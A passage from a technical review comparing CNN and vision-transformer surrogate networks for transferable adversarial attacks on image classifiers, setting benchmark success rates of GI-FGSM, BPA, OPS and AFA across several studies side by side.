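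Its GI-FGSM and P2FA results agree with the ResNet-50 rows of Shaar and colleagues to within 1.5 points on every shared target except ViT, where they differ by 3 to 4 points. The two studies very probably used the same ResNet-50 network.

Wang and colleagues recommend PyTorch's current default weights for ResNets. Those weights come from a newer training recipe that uses Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, all of which made surrogates worse in the experiments on smoothness and gradient similarity. VGG-16's weights come from an older, simpler recipe. If Wang and colleagues followed their own advice in the benchmark, the March 2026 table compares a VGG trained with the older recipe to a ResNet trained in a way that hurts transfer.

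*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much this could matter. It also ran GI-FGSM from a ResNet-50 with ten steps and a budget of 16. The attack fooled MobileNet-v2 on 92.5% of images and Inception-v3 on 60.6%, an average of 76.6%. In Shaar and colleagues' table, ResNet-50 averaged 57.3% on networks of the same two kinds, and VGG-16 averaged 75.3%. The two ResNet-50 averages therefore differ by 19.3 points, about as much as VGG-16's 18-point lead over ResNet-50 in Shaar and colleagues' table.

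The two studies may also have used different weights for the targets, so the surrogate may not account for the whole gap. The higher rates don't extend to ViT. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 fooled it on only 17.2% of images, close to the 15.7% in the other study. Newer ResNet weights could explain much of VGG-16's lead on convolutional targets, but they don't explain why VGG-16 does poorly on ViT.

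Shaar and colleagues don't say whether their VGG-16 has batch normalization either. They cite the original 2014 design, so it probably doesn't. Its absence would also fit the model's good results with GI-FGSM, since the version with batch normalization was a weaker surrogate in earlier untargeted tests.

In the benchmark, the attack can matter more than the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, average success on the four transformers ranged from 12.3% with I-FGSM to 94.8% with OPS, which computes gradients over randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. In the March table, changing the surrogate while keeping the same attack shifted success by at most 35 points. OPS also stayed within a strict budget of 16, so high success rates on transformers require neither a VGG nor perturbations above that limit.

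Some of the newer attacks might help VGG in particular. BPA, one of the attacks in the benchmark, replaces the on-off derivative of each ReLU with a smooth one and spreads the gradient of a max-pooling layer over all its inputs instead of sending it only to the largest. From ResNet-50 it averaged 58.0% on the transformers, against 30.7% for linear backpropagation, which changes only the ReLUs. If the gradients blocked by its five max-pooling layers limit VGG-16 as a surrogate, BPA should help it more than it helps a ResNet, but the benchmark has no results for BPA from a VGG.

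### Transformers as surrogates

Adversarial perturbations transfer much better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the opposite direction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with GI-FGSM, perturbations made on ResNet-101 fooled ViT-B/16 on 19.6% of images, while those made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-101 on 75.6%. Most of this gap could be because ViT is hard to fool.

The next table therefore compares surrogates on the same two targets from Zhang and colleagues' tests, Inception-v3 and VGG-19 with batch normalization. AFA, their own attack, averages gradients from 20 random points around the image at each step to find a perturbation that works across a wide region.

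| Surrogate | VGG-19, GI-FGSM | VGG-19, AFA | Inception-v3, GI-FGSM | Inception-v3, AFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0 | 89.8 | 66.6 | 84.1 |
| Swin-T | 72.4 | 94.7 | 49.5 | 87.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.3 | 97.9 | 60.6 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0 | 96.2 | 63.8 | 89.4 |

With GI-FGSM, ViT was a better surrogate than either ResNet against Inception-v3 and came within two points of the best surrogate against VGG-19. With AFA, both ResNets beat both transformers on both targets. Swin gained more from AFA than ViT did and overtook it. The ranking of surrogates therefore depends on the attack even when none of them is a VGG.

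VGG is easy to fool with attacks crafted on transformers. The February benchmark includes ten attacks designed for ViT surrogates, and VGG-16 was the easiest of the four convolutional targets to fool with nine of them. On average, these attacks fooled VGG-16 on 78.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 51.4%. ResNet-50 was the hardest of the four to fool with all ten. This is consistent with its newer weights, since Wang and colleagues note that the updated ResNets are more robust. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, attacks crafted on ViT fooled ResNet-101 more often than Inception-v3.

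*Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found a smaller gap with a Swin surrogate. Its attack fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of images, ResNet-50 on 85.2% and ViT-B/16 on 85.4%.

None of these studies used both a VGG and a transformer as surrogates in the same experiment. The closest comparison is between two studies that ran GI-FGSM against MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. As surrogates, ViT averaged 77.1% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and VGG-16 averaged 75.3% in Shaar and colleagues'. The same two studies' ResNet-50 results differ by 19 points, so we can't rank VGG-16 against ViT from a difference of two points.
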